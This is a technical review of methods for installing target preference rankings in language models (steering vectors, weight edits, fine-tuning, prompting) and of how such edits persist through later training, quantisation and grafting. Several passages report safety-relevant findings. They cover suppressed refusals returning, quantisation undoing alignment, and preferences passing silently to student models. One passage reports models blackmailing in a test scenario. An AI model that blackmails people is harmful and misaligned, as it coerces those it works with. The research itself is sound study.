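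Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades when later training contradicts it. SOLAR fits this explanation poorly because it lost the whole brevity effect, even though they report that the data contained little that contradicted brevity. They also didn't vary the share of contradictory examples, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The preservation score works for utilities too if we replace answer length with log-odds. Suppose an edit moves the log-odds of choosing x over y from 1 to −1, and later training moves them back to −0.5. The score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A developer would need to calculate the score separately for each group of outcomes, because later training might, for example, reverse the new ranking of countries but leave the ranking of tax policies unchanged.

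### The edit can remain when the behaviour has gone

Glass and colleagues also measured how much of each edit remained in the weights. For a steering direction d and a weight matrix W, the row vector dᵀW describes how strongly each input to the matrix contributes to d. The edit lengthens or shortens this vector. The recovery ratio is the share of the change in length that later training undoes, so 0 means the edit is intact and 1 means the vector is back to its original length.

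Across all 20 training runs, recovery averaged 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%. For the refusal intervention under SFT, 69% of the original behaviour had returned, but only 1% of the original length had.

Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, but most of this change was at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. For example, suppose dᵀW is (10, 0) and the edit halves it to (5, 0). If training then adds (0.02, 0.3), the vector's length grows from 5 to 5.03, which recovers about 0.6% of the length the edit removed.

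The measurements cover only the two types of matrix that carried the edit, so the behaviour must have returned through changes elsewhere or through changes in these matrices that didn't reverse the edit. A developer therefore can't confirm that target utilities have survived by finding the edit in the weights. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. Where the operator has the necessary access, they prefer vectors added at inference time, because the operator can recompute them for the new weights.

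Models can also lose edited facts when later training leaves the edited weights unchanged. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into models with MEMIT and two other methods, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. In one experiment, they trained only the layers that the edit hadn't touched, and the models lost more of the new facts than when all layers were trained.

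How many facts survived depended heavily on the model. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning reduced the rate of successful edits by about 5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama-2-7B. LoRA reduced it by just under 30% on average across three models. Larger batches of edits were sometimes more fragile, which is a concern for a target with hundreds of outcomes. In GPT-J, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate from 99% to 89% after 100 edits, and from 97% to 67% after 10,000. In Llama-2-7B, by contrast, MEMIT had installed only about half of the 10,000 facts, and LoRA left this share unchanged.

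*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL's original knowledge survived fine-tuning better than facts added with ROME or MEMIT. If preferences behave the same way, later training would weaken installed utilities faster than the model's original ones.

### Opinions installed by fine-tuning

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on fine-tuned preferences. They trained models on answers to US opinion surveys, using 200 questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often gave different answers. Their agreement score is the number of times the model gave the Democrats' most common answer, divided by the number of times it gave either party's. The survey answers express opinions rather than utilities over outcomes, but the training sets a target and the score measures how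 closely the model follows it.

Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version again on rewordings of the same questions, with a different mixture of answers. After a second round of SFT, the original preference had little effect. All eleven versions reached an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic.

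Direct preference optimisation preserved much more of the original preference. Training on a balanced set of answers left each version close to where it started, and the more partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers sampled from the model, some versions couldn't become balanced with any mixture. A likely reason is that GRPO has almost nothing to compare when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

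A developer can correct a badly chosen target with a second round of SFT, but anyone else who fine-tunes the model on the same subject can replace the target just as easily.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the preferences of models that had been through two or three stages of training. In separate tests, they fine-tuned each model further on the opposing party's answers and scaled down the weight changes from the last stage. The table shows how many of the answers that matched the model's preferred party switched to the other party's.

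| Preference after the first stage | Final preference | Further fine-tuning, two / three stages | Scaled-down changes, two / three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 20% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% / 28% | 1% / 6% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% / 83% | 59% / 57% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% / 62% | 48% / 21% |

Preferences were easier to reverse when they had replaced opposite ones. Target utilities usually replace a ranking that the model already has, so they probably resemble the cases in the bottom two rows more than those in the top two. A model could score high right after training despite this weakness.

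Part of the result for scaled-down changes is unsurprising, because partly undoing the last training stage partly restores the earlier model. Merging can also weaken an edit. Averaging the weights of an edited model with those of its unedited version keeps only half of the edit, which may be too little to reverse a ranking even if the full edit did.

Most later training is unrelated to the target utilities. *Value Drifts* attributes the small effect of standard preference training on a model's stances to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually take similar stances. Some stances still moved noticeably. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of direct preference optimisation, and by 0.20 with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Glass and colleagues used for RLHF.

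A further experiment used 9,453 pairs of answers with clearly opposed stances. When the preferred answer supported immigration, direct preference optimisation raised the probability that Llama-3-3B took a supportive stance by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening this penalty allowed larger shifts. When the preferred answer opposed immigration, direct preference optimisation moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Installed utilities therefore seem fairly safe from later preference training unless that training favours one stance on the same outcomes.

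### Compressing the model

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. It uses no new training data, but it can still disturb an edit. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and an edit adds 0.001 to a weight. About nine times out of ten the rounded weight doesn't change, and otherwise it changes by a full 0.01. Over many weights the average change is still about 0.001, but the rounding errors add noise to the utilities, which could swap outcomes that are close together in the ranking.

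*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that quantizing models to 4 bits per weight made their answers biased on between 2.2% and 5.6% of the test items about social groups on which the original models had shown no bias. The models' errors in predicting ordinary text rose by less than 3%, so a standard quality check would have missed the problem. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy, which can stay almost the same while many individual answers change.

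Rounding a model's weights can also bring back what training had removed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier research in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. This result may not apply to installed utilities, because forgetting a fact is different from acquiring a preference ranking, and no known study has measured installed utilities before and after quantisation. A developer could avoid rounding a LoRA edit by keeping it in a separate file at full precision, but rounding would still change the base model's weights.

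### Carrying the edit to another version

A developer can save an edit's weight changes and add them again after later training, so the edit doesn't have to survive that training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* calls this grafting. The paper fine-tunes a base model, which has had no instruction training, on synthetic documents that describe a false fact or an unusual behaviour, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. It then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model.

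They compared grafting with training the chat model on the documents directly. To measure the damage, they fitted Thurstonian utilities and calculated how decisive the model's choices were. Converted to the average probability of choosing the preferred item in each pair, their results are:

| Model | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 67% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 71% | 87% |

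Direct training made the models much less decisive, even though the documents weren't meant to do that. The post *your model organisms might be fried* reports a similar loss of decisiveness in most of the models tested, all of which researchers had deliberately trained to show some flaw. A later round of fine-tuning could therefore leave the target utilities in the right order but make the preferences weaker.

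The same grafted changes worked on several later versions of a model. In OLMo-3-32B, changes trained before instruction tuning didn't reduce the final chat model's decisiveness, but changes trained at later stages reduced it considerably. However, the grafted model showed the intended behaviour less clearly than the directly trained one, scoring 42 compared with 57 on a 100-point scale.

Another experiment shows that later training can erode values and that grafting can restore them. Cho and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents describing good values, then put it through SFT and reinforcement learning. They reported that before these later stages the model never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, while a control model did so 19% of the time. When the grafting researchers tested the later versions, the blackmail rate was 31.5% after SFT and 32.5% after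 reinforcement learning, not far below the control's 37% and 45%. Adding the weight changes from the document training to the control model after each stage lowered its rate to 1.2% and 0.2%.

The experiment shows that the change can be moved to a later version of the model. It doesn't show whether the change would survive more training there, because nobody trained the grafted models further. A developer would have to add the change again after each round of training.

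Changes trained on forced-choice questions may also transfer less easily than changes trained on documents. When the researchers trained the changes on conversations containing bad medical advice, the grafted model misbehaved in only 0.13% of answers at normal strength, compared with 15% for the directly trained model. At three times the strength, it misbehaved in 15.8%. They saw the same mismatch with other chat data. A developer who trains target utilities on forced-choice questions would therefore need to find a new strength for each version. The developer would also need to check the result against the target probabilities, because tripling the weight changes doesn't necessarily triple every gap between utilities.

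Preferences can also spread to other models that are trained on a model's answers. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite opinions answer ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on 5,000 of those answers at a time. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', even when the smaller model came from a different family. A developer who corrects a bad set of target utilities therefore also has to check any models trained on the old model's answers.

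## Which methods work on open and closed models

Anyone with a model's weights can apply all four methods and read the resulting choice probabilities from the logits. The company behind a closed model can do the same, but its customers can at most send training examples to a fine-tuning service, and often they can only send prompts.

| Access | Steering vector or ReFT | Rank-one weight edit | Supervised fine-tuning | How to check the result |
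|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, on written answers or probabilities | Exact probabilities from the logits |
| Fine-tuning service (OpenAI, Google) | No | Perhaps a trained one, on some Gemini models | Yes, on written answers | Repeated sampling |
| Text in, text out | No | No | No | Repeated sampling |

### Running an edit on an open model

With open weights, the choice of method depends partly on what the developer has to distribute and run. The sizes below assume two bytes per number and, except in the last row, an edit to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

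| Edit | What the developer ships | Extra work while the model runs | Different targets for different requests | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 8 KB, plus code to add it | One vector addition per token | Yes | Stop adding it |
| LoReFT, rank one | 16 KB, plus code | A small calculation on a few prompt tokens | Yes | Turn it off |
| Rank-one weight edit, kept separate | 37 KB, plus code | A small calculation on every token | Yes | Turn it off |
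| Rank-one weight edit, merged into the weights | One changed matrix of 117 MB | None | No | Restore the old matrix |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | A new 16 GB model | None | No | Load the old model |

The fourth column matters to an operator whose customers want different target utilities. Three customers would need three 16 GB copies of the model under full fine-tuning, but they can share one copy under steering if the serving software can add a different vector for each request.

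Steering's weak point is its software support. In April 2026, Ostermann and colleagues wrote that steering still relied on custom code and manual tuning. They wanted a library that would do for steering what Hugging Face's PEFT does for LoRA and similar methods, with ready-made vectors and tested recipes for choosing layers. ReFT already has its own library, PyReFT.

An operator can avoid the extra code by folding the edit into the weights. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out which edits allow this. They start with a probe that scores an activation x for some concept:

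f(x) = xᵀQx + q·x + c

Q is a symmetric matrix, q a vector and c a number. The score rises fastest in the direction 2Qx + q, so steering with strength α replaces x with

x + α(2Qx + q) = (I + 2αQ)x + αq

Steering with a quadratic probe replaces x with a matrix times x plus a constant. If a weight matrix W produced x, the operator can replace W with (I + 2αQ)W, add αq to the bias, and delete the steering code. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only those up to quadratic allow this. With a more complicated smooth probe, the model has to recompute the direction for every token.

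They say the resulting model works with existing serving software without changes, but a layer without a bias term has nowhere to put αq. The same algebra applies to some other edits. The input-dependent steering of Hsu and colleagues is also a matrix times the activation plus a constant, so an operator could fold it into any matrix that takes the steered activation as input. LoReFT has this form too, but it acts only on selected tokens, whereas a changed weight matrix acts on all of them.

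### How the methods rate on eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they regularly report it as a limitation, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or task-dependent.

| Criterion | Prompting | Steering vector (difference of activations) | ReFT and other trained steering | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
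|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | 0 | 0 | + | + | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | + | + | 0 | − |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | 0 | + | − |
| Data efficiency | + | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| Composability (combining several edits) | + | 0 | 0 | + | − |
| Usability | + | 0 | 0 | − | − |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | + | − |

Ostermann and colleagues call these ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and several are debatable. ReFT gets a zero for combining edits because this hasn't been tested, whereas steering vectors get a zero because directions that aren't at right angles are known to interfere with each other. They give LoRA a plus on the same criterion, but elsewhere in the paper they describe combining several LoRA modules cleanly as an open problem. They don't rate directly calculated weight edits such as ROME.

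Steering vectors get a plus for specificity partly because they lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 2% to 4%. But such a test wouldn't detect the harmful compliance that Gilg and colleagues found when they steered every token.

The minus for the reversibility of full fine-tuning seems too harsh. A developer who kept the original weights can load them again, although Ostermann and colleagues write that going back requires retraining from the base model. Reversal is difficult when the developer wants to remove the target utilities but keep something else the model learned in the same training.

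These ratings also come from ordinary tasks and single traits, not from rankings. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when a change should be global, permanent and general, and steering when it should be temporary or conditional. Target utilities that should hold for every user fall in the first group.

Steering also raises an accountability problem, since an operator can switch it on and off during use. Someone who downloads an edited model can subtract the original weights and see that a matrix has changed. A customer who only receives text from a server has no comparable way to tell whether the operator is adding a steering vector.

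### What fine-tuning services offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its schedule as of November 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

A fine-tuned model works only while its base model is available. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on 14 January 2027, so a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned at the start of that month would normally be usable for less than two weeks. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

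Lu and colleagues used the service to train GPT-4o towards their two utility functions for games. Groups new to the service can no longer repeat that experiment, and soon nobody outside OpenAI will be able to.

In May 2026, OpenAI's interface accepted three kinds of training job: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. None of these lets the customer add a vector to the activations. That month, a customer wrote in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

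Google still sells fine-tuning through its cloud platform. As of April 2026, the simpler Gemini API had offered no model for fine-tuning since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. In December 2025, Google Cloud customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and two 2.0 models. They could upload up to 10 million text examples in a file of at most 1 GB. Google stored the data and the tuned model in the region the customer chose, but could move the computation to other regions in the US or EU.

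The customer could also choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4 or 8, or 16 on the smaller 2.5 models. This is probably the rank of a LoRA-style edit, in which case a size of 1 would give the customer a trained rank-one weight edit on a closed model. They couldn't choose or inspect its vectors, so it wouldn't help them study how the edit works.

Google Cloud also advised customers to turn off the model's step-by-step thinking for tuned tasks, or set it as low as possible, because the training doesn't include it. A developer who installs target utilities this way should also test the model with thinking on, since the utilities may not carry over.

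By August 2026, Google Cloud also offered preference tuning, which trains Gemini on human feedback. Sources differ on which models customers could tune. StreamingMeme's June news item, *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite alongside the 2.5 series. But that same month, a customer who posted *Allowlist request* on Google's forum could select only 2.5 models. Another customer reported in April, in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, that Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 October 2026.

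The only report on Anthropic is second-hand. Tessl, a software company, wrote in 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Mistral has released the weights of some of its models, which allowed Cao and colleagues, for example, to train steering vectors for Mistral-7B without the company's help.

Cloud services also fine-tune open models. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that trains models such as Llama 3.1 with LoRA or by updating all the weights. Developers who lack the hardware for training can use such a service and still apply the other three methods to their own copy of the original model.

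### Turning a 70% target into written answers

The citizen-assembly experiment trained the model on vote shares, but fine-tuning services usually accept only written answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* (August 2026) describes a training file of at least ten lines, each containing a conversation that ends with the one answer the model should give.

A developer can approximate a target of 70% for option A by including the same question ten times, seven times with the answer "A" and three times with "B". The total loss is then

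−7 log P(A) − 3 log P(B) = 10 × (−0.7 log P(A) − 0.3 log P(B))

This is ten times the loss for a 70% soft label, so its minimum is also at P(A) = 0.7. In practice the probability may fluctuate around 0.7, because the service can spread the ten copies over different training steps.

To keep the model from learning a letter bias, the developer should add ten more copies with the outcomes swapped, seven of them answered "B". The number of copies also limits precision, since ten copies can express 0.7 but not 0.73, which would take a hundred. Six copies are enough for the citizens' votes, because they can reproduce any split of six votes exactly. The 10,196 training questions would become 61,176 lines, well within Google's limit. The cost would rise, though, because Google Cloud charges for the tokens in the file multiplied by the number of passes through it.

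If the target is a utility function, the developer can calculate a target probability for any pair of outcomes, so repeating questions may be wasteful. A file of 100,000 lines could contain 10,000 pairs ten times each, or 100,000 different pairs once each, with every answer drawn at random according to its target probability. With 500 outcomes, the second file covers 80% of all possible pairs. Each outcome appears in about 400 lines, so the noise from the random draws tends to cancel, as it does with the citizens' votes.

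A model that passes over the file many times can memorise each random answer, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. A developer who uses single answers should therefore make few passes. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes, so the developer can go back to an earlier one if the final version has overfitted. With ten copies of each question, even a model that memorised the file would answer "A" 70% of the time.

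The same trick fails with direct preference optimisation. Its loss depends on how far training has moved the log-odds of A over B from their starting value. Call that change Δ. If a share s of the training pairs mark A as the better answer, the loss is lowest when

Δ = log(s/(1 − s)) / β

where β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. With s = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a common setting, Δ is 8.5. A model that started out indifferent would end up choosing A more than 99.9% of the time. To reach 70%, the developer would have to mark A as better in only 52% of the pairs, and a model with a different starting preference would need a different share. Reinforcement learning is no better suited. If "A" always earns a higher reward than "B", the model earns most by always answering "A", unless a penalty keeps it close to where it started.

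Outsiders also can't use the activation penalty from the citizen-assembly experiment. They can instead mix ordinary requests into the training file, with the original model's responses as the answers.

Checking the result takes many queries. When the true probability is 0.70, a single pair needs 400 samples to reach a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to estimate the average error over many pairs.

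### Prompting towards target costs

Without a fine-tuning service, an outsider can only describe the target in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested how well this works for a small set of utilities. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked them either to make a diagnosis or to defer the decision. Each target consisted of penalties for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill), a false negative (missing an illness) and deferring.

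The test covered heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The prompt simply stated the three costs.

Yamin and colleagues estimated which costs a model was actually acting on from its decisions. They first asked it, in a separate conversation, how likely the patient was to be ill. They then assumed that it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−expected cost). Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of illness, and the costs are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deferring costs 0.5. Under this assumption, the model would defer 43% of the time, diagnose illness 35% of the time and rule it out 21% of the time. They then searched by computer for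 the costs that make the observed decisions most likely, and interpreted only the ratios between them.

Progress towards the target was measured on a logarithmic scale. If a model's decisions initially imply that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, and the target is eight times as bad, reaching four times counts as halfway.

Stating the costs usually moved the ratios in the right direction, but how far they moved varied a lot. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, between 80% and 120% of the way there. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and this happened most often with DeepSeek.

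This result concerns utilities themselves, though only three at a time. It shows that a prompt can fail even when the target is very short and the model has just read it. In Buchanan and Foster's risk experiment, fine-tuning came much closer to a similarly small target, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

The models did seem to follow some set of costs after the prompt. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the prompt would improve each model's decisions if the model adopted the target costs exactly, and these predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. When they instead used the costs implied by the prompted decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. Some of the increase is expected, because those costs were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict.

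Asking a model about its own costs is a poor way to check the result. Without a target in the prompt, the costs that models reported matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the estimated costs matched 61% to 82%. The estimated costs have an advantage because they were chosen to fit those decisions, but the gap is very large for some models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs matched 24% of decisions and the estimated costs matched 82%.

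A prompt can change a model's preferences even when it doesn't describe any. When Yamin and colleagues told the models the true probability of illness, the models became more decisive, as if they now assigned deferring a lower utility. An operator who has tuned a prompt to reach target utilities should therefore test it again after adding any other information, including plain facts.

The operator could list the target utilities of all 500 outcomes in the prompt. At about 15 tokens per outcome, this would add 7,500 tokens to every request. The model could then answer any forced-choice question about these outcomes by looking up their utilities, so a high score would mostly show that it can read a table. A more informative test would use outcomes missing from the list, because the model would have to infer their utilities from the listed ones.

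## What the results show about where preferences are stored

An edit can change a model's choices by acting on any step between the description of an outcome and the letter the model writes as its answer. A change in choices therefore doesn't show that the edit reached the place where the model stores its preferences.

### Four different claims

"The preferences are in layer 20" could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

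| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A researcher can read the preferences at a layer | A probe predicts the model's utilities from the activations there |
| A researcher can change them at a layer | Altering the activations there changes the choice |
| The model computes them at a layer | The layer's input lacks the utilities, its output contains them, and later layers depend on that output |
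| Particular weights store them | Changing those weights changes the preferences, and equally well-made edits elsewhere fail |

Even in a very simple network, one of these claims can be true of a layer while another is false. Suppose layer 5 computes an outcome's utility and writes it to the residual stream, and layer 30 turns it into an answer. A probe would find the utility and a steering vector would work at any layer between the two, but the utility is computed in layer 5.

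Claims about storage are the hardest to establish. If a model works out the utility of "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" from what it knows about poverty and a general tendency to favour human welfare, its weights store that knowledge and that tendency, but they may not store a utility for that outcome.

### What probes can read

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance from the model's activations for that outcome alone, then checked how well the predicted utilities matched the model's choices. Accuracy at the best layer rose with model size, and in the largest models it approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The direct fit has separate parameters for every outcome, whereas the probe has only the activations to work from, so this is good evidence that something close to a large model's utilities can be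 computed as a linear function of its activations.

A probe's success isn't evidence that the models use the information it recovers. A probe could probably also recover the number of words in an outcome's description, but that wouldn't show that the model ranks outcomes by length. The probe might also pick up facts about an outcome, such as how many people die, and learn for itself how the model's choices depend on them. Gilg and colleagues found some support for this worry. At the end of the user's message, a probe on a separate text encoder distinguished harmful requests from benign ones better than their probe on the language model did.

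A better test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography to play and changed one sentence, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them dull. When they compared the probe's results for the two versions, the matching task ranked first of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

Gemma also processed finished answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 benign ones on the same topics. In the default role, the probe scored the harmful answers 4.52 lower on average. Under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 higher, while the text-encoder probe still scored them lower. So Gemma's probe tracks something that changes with the persona and that the text encoder mostly doesn't capture. In Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's message, the persona shrank the gap but did not reverse it, so the reversal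 is fairly fragile.

Different personas seem to share part of this representation. The probe trained on Gemma's default role predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' utilities correlate negatively. But when Gilg and colleagues applied probes trained on one non-default persona to another, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with the second's.

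### Does fine-tuning amount to adding one vector?

If fine-tuning changed preferences by adding one vector to the activations, that would be a strong argument for a compact representation. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out a derivation of this kind for direct preference optimisation. Let h(x) be the final activation for prompt x, and let e(y) be the row for token y in the matrix that turns activations into logits. For a single next token, the log-odds of the preferred token y⁺ over the dispreferred token y⁻ are

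log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = h(x)·(e(y⁺) − e(y⁻))

The quickest way to raise these log-odds is to move h(x) along e(y⁺) − e(y⁻). If that direction were the same for every example, training would approximately add a constant:

h_after(x) ≈ h_before(x) + αd

The first formula is exact, though for longer answers only where the two answers first differ. The second needs an additional assumption because different examples usually compare different tokens. Jafari and colleagues use a local approximation from earlier work, under which d stays roughly fixed.

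In forced-choice questions, the two tokens are always "A" and "B", so training pushes the final activation along e(A) − e(B) when the target favours option A and in the opposite direction when it favours option B. At the start of direct preference optimisation, every pair has the same weight, so the pushes average to zero if A and B are right equally often. The derivation therefore predicts no constant vector for a balanced set of utility questions.

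What remains depends on the input. Take the last layer's down-projection, ignore the rescaling after it, and let z be its input at the answer position. From the same formula, the first training step changes this matrix by a multiple of

(e(A) − e(B))(z̄_A − z̄_B)ᵀ

where z̄_A is the average input when option A is right and z̄_B the average when option B is right. This is a rank-one weight edit. Its row vector detects whatever distinguishes the two kinds of question, and its column vector pushes towards the matching letter. Later steps and other layers complicate the picture, but training on target utilities starts out here as a rank-one edit, whereas a steering vector would only add a letter bias.

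Jafari and colleagues treat the fixed direction as a limitation because it can't represent arbitrary behaviour that depends on context. Their method instead trains low-rank changes to the attention matrices.

The experimental support for the one-vector account comes mostly from studies of traits. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks or avoid them, LoRA in a single layer from about 20 to 30 worked as well as LoRA in every layer. The tokens closest to the vector added by safety training included "cautious" and "lowering", along with similar words in other languages. The training seems to have drawn on a concept of caution that the model already had.

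However, their results don't identify a single stored direction, because on another task, learning an unnamed mathematical function, training with different random seeds produced vectors with little similarity to each other. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the single-vector analysis to models trained to write insecure code and to play a word game, which are again behaviours rather than utilities.

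In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a real, though very simple, preference. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on 10,000 such examples with rank-8 LoRA often came to favour the same animal. They then compared the average shift that the prompt caused in the teacher's activations with the average shift that training caused in the student's.

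The student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's during training. When the student was instead trained on numbers from a neutrally prompted teacher, the similarity was only about 0.1. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it favour the animal much more often, and undoing the trained change along that vector removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, how strongly the teacher's vector steered the model correlated at 0.75 with how well the student learned the preference.

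This is the clearest case of fine-tuning installing a preference mainly through one vector, but up to half of the effect remained without the vector's contribution, and training all the weights didn't transmit the preference in any of the three models tested. Blank and colleagues found that students could still pick up a steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently. The result may therefore reflect low-rank training more than how models hold preferences.

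Results on mathematics are similar. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. The paper explains this by assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, then treats the results as direct evidence for that assumption. The results fit the assumption but can't confirm it, because a vector that created a useful new feature would also have raised the scores.

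### Reading, steering and copying at different layers

Gilg and colleagues ran three kinds of test on Gemma's 62 layers, and each worked in a different range.

| Test | Tokens | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reading utilities with a probe | End of the user's message | Some signal by layer 2, best around layers 26 to 35, still present near the end |
| Steering the choice | The two tasks | Layers 17 to 26, strongest at 23 |
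| Copying in an activation from the same question with the tasks swapped | End of the user's message | Rises from layer 25, changes over half of choices at 28 to 34, almost none at 35 |

Steering worked best at layer 23 and probing at layer 32, but the tests also used different tokens, so the gap doesn't show that the preference is stored in two places. The pattern would make sense if Gemma evaluated each task at the task's own tokens, moved the result to the end of the message through attention, and then used it to answer. Changing a task's tokens after the result had moved would be too late to affect the answer. Gilg and colleagues propose roughly this account and call the evidence for it tentative.

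The difference between predicting utilities from a layer and changing choices by editing it is clearest at layer 35. A probe there still predicts utilities well, but replacing the activation almost never changes the choice, presumably because later layers have already received the information they use.

In the copying test, copying the activation at all layers changed only 57% of choices across 9,611 questions, so in many cases the end of the message didn't determine the answer alone.

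Steering a model with a direction does not show that the model needs that direction. Removing the probe's direction hardly changed Gemma's choices, even at layer 23, where adding it was very effective. Removing a random direction changed more of them, with only 75% to 96% staying the same. The simplest explanation, which Gilg and colleagues favour, is that many directions encode the choice. They also suggest that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but that fits poorly with the larger effect of removing a random direction.

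### Editing as evidence of location

Work on factual knowledge had already cast doubt on choosing where to edit a model by finding where it stores information. Meng and colleagues supported ROME with causal tracing, in which a researcher garbles the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations one place at a time, and notes where this brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results did not help identify which MLP layer to edit when replacing a fact. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

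Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behavior is stored in a model. They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer 817 questions about common misconceptions more truthfully. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads (parallel units that move information between tokens), they used probes to select the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones.

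With simple steering vectors, editing those 16 heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then trained rank-one edits for each set of heads, to find the best edit they could at each location. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Without this second result, most researchers would take the first as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

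A single head could even be enough. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the best result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference between selected and random heads came from the quality of the vectors. A head that gives a good probe also gives a good difference of means, so finding the location was not independent of making the edit.

This is less surprising given the structure of a transformer, in which every head adds its output to the same residual stream, much as every line on a bill adds to the total. Changing any line by £10 changes the total by £10, but that doesn't show which line made the bill so high.

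In a partial exception, the heads chosen by probes did slightly better than random ones when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the model's own writing. Location might therefore matter a little more for utilities measured with forced-choice questions, which also score fixed answers. Wang and Veitch warn that this result isn't rigorous evidence of localisation either.

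Glass and colleagues found that refusals returned during later training, even though the edit that had suppressed them stayed almost intact. This suggests that the model has other ways of producing refusals.

### What each method can show

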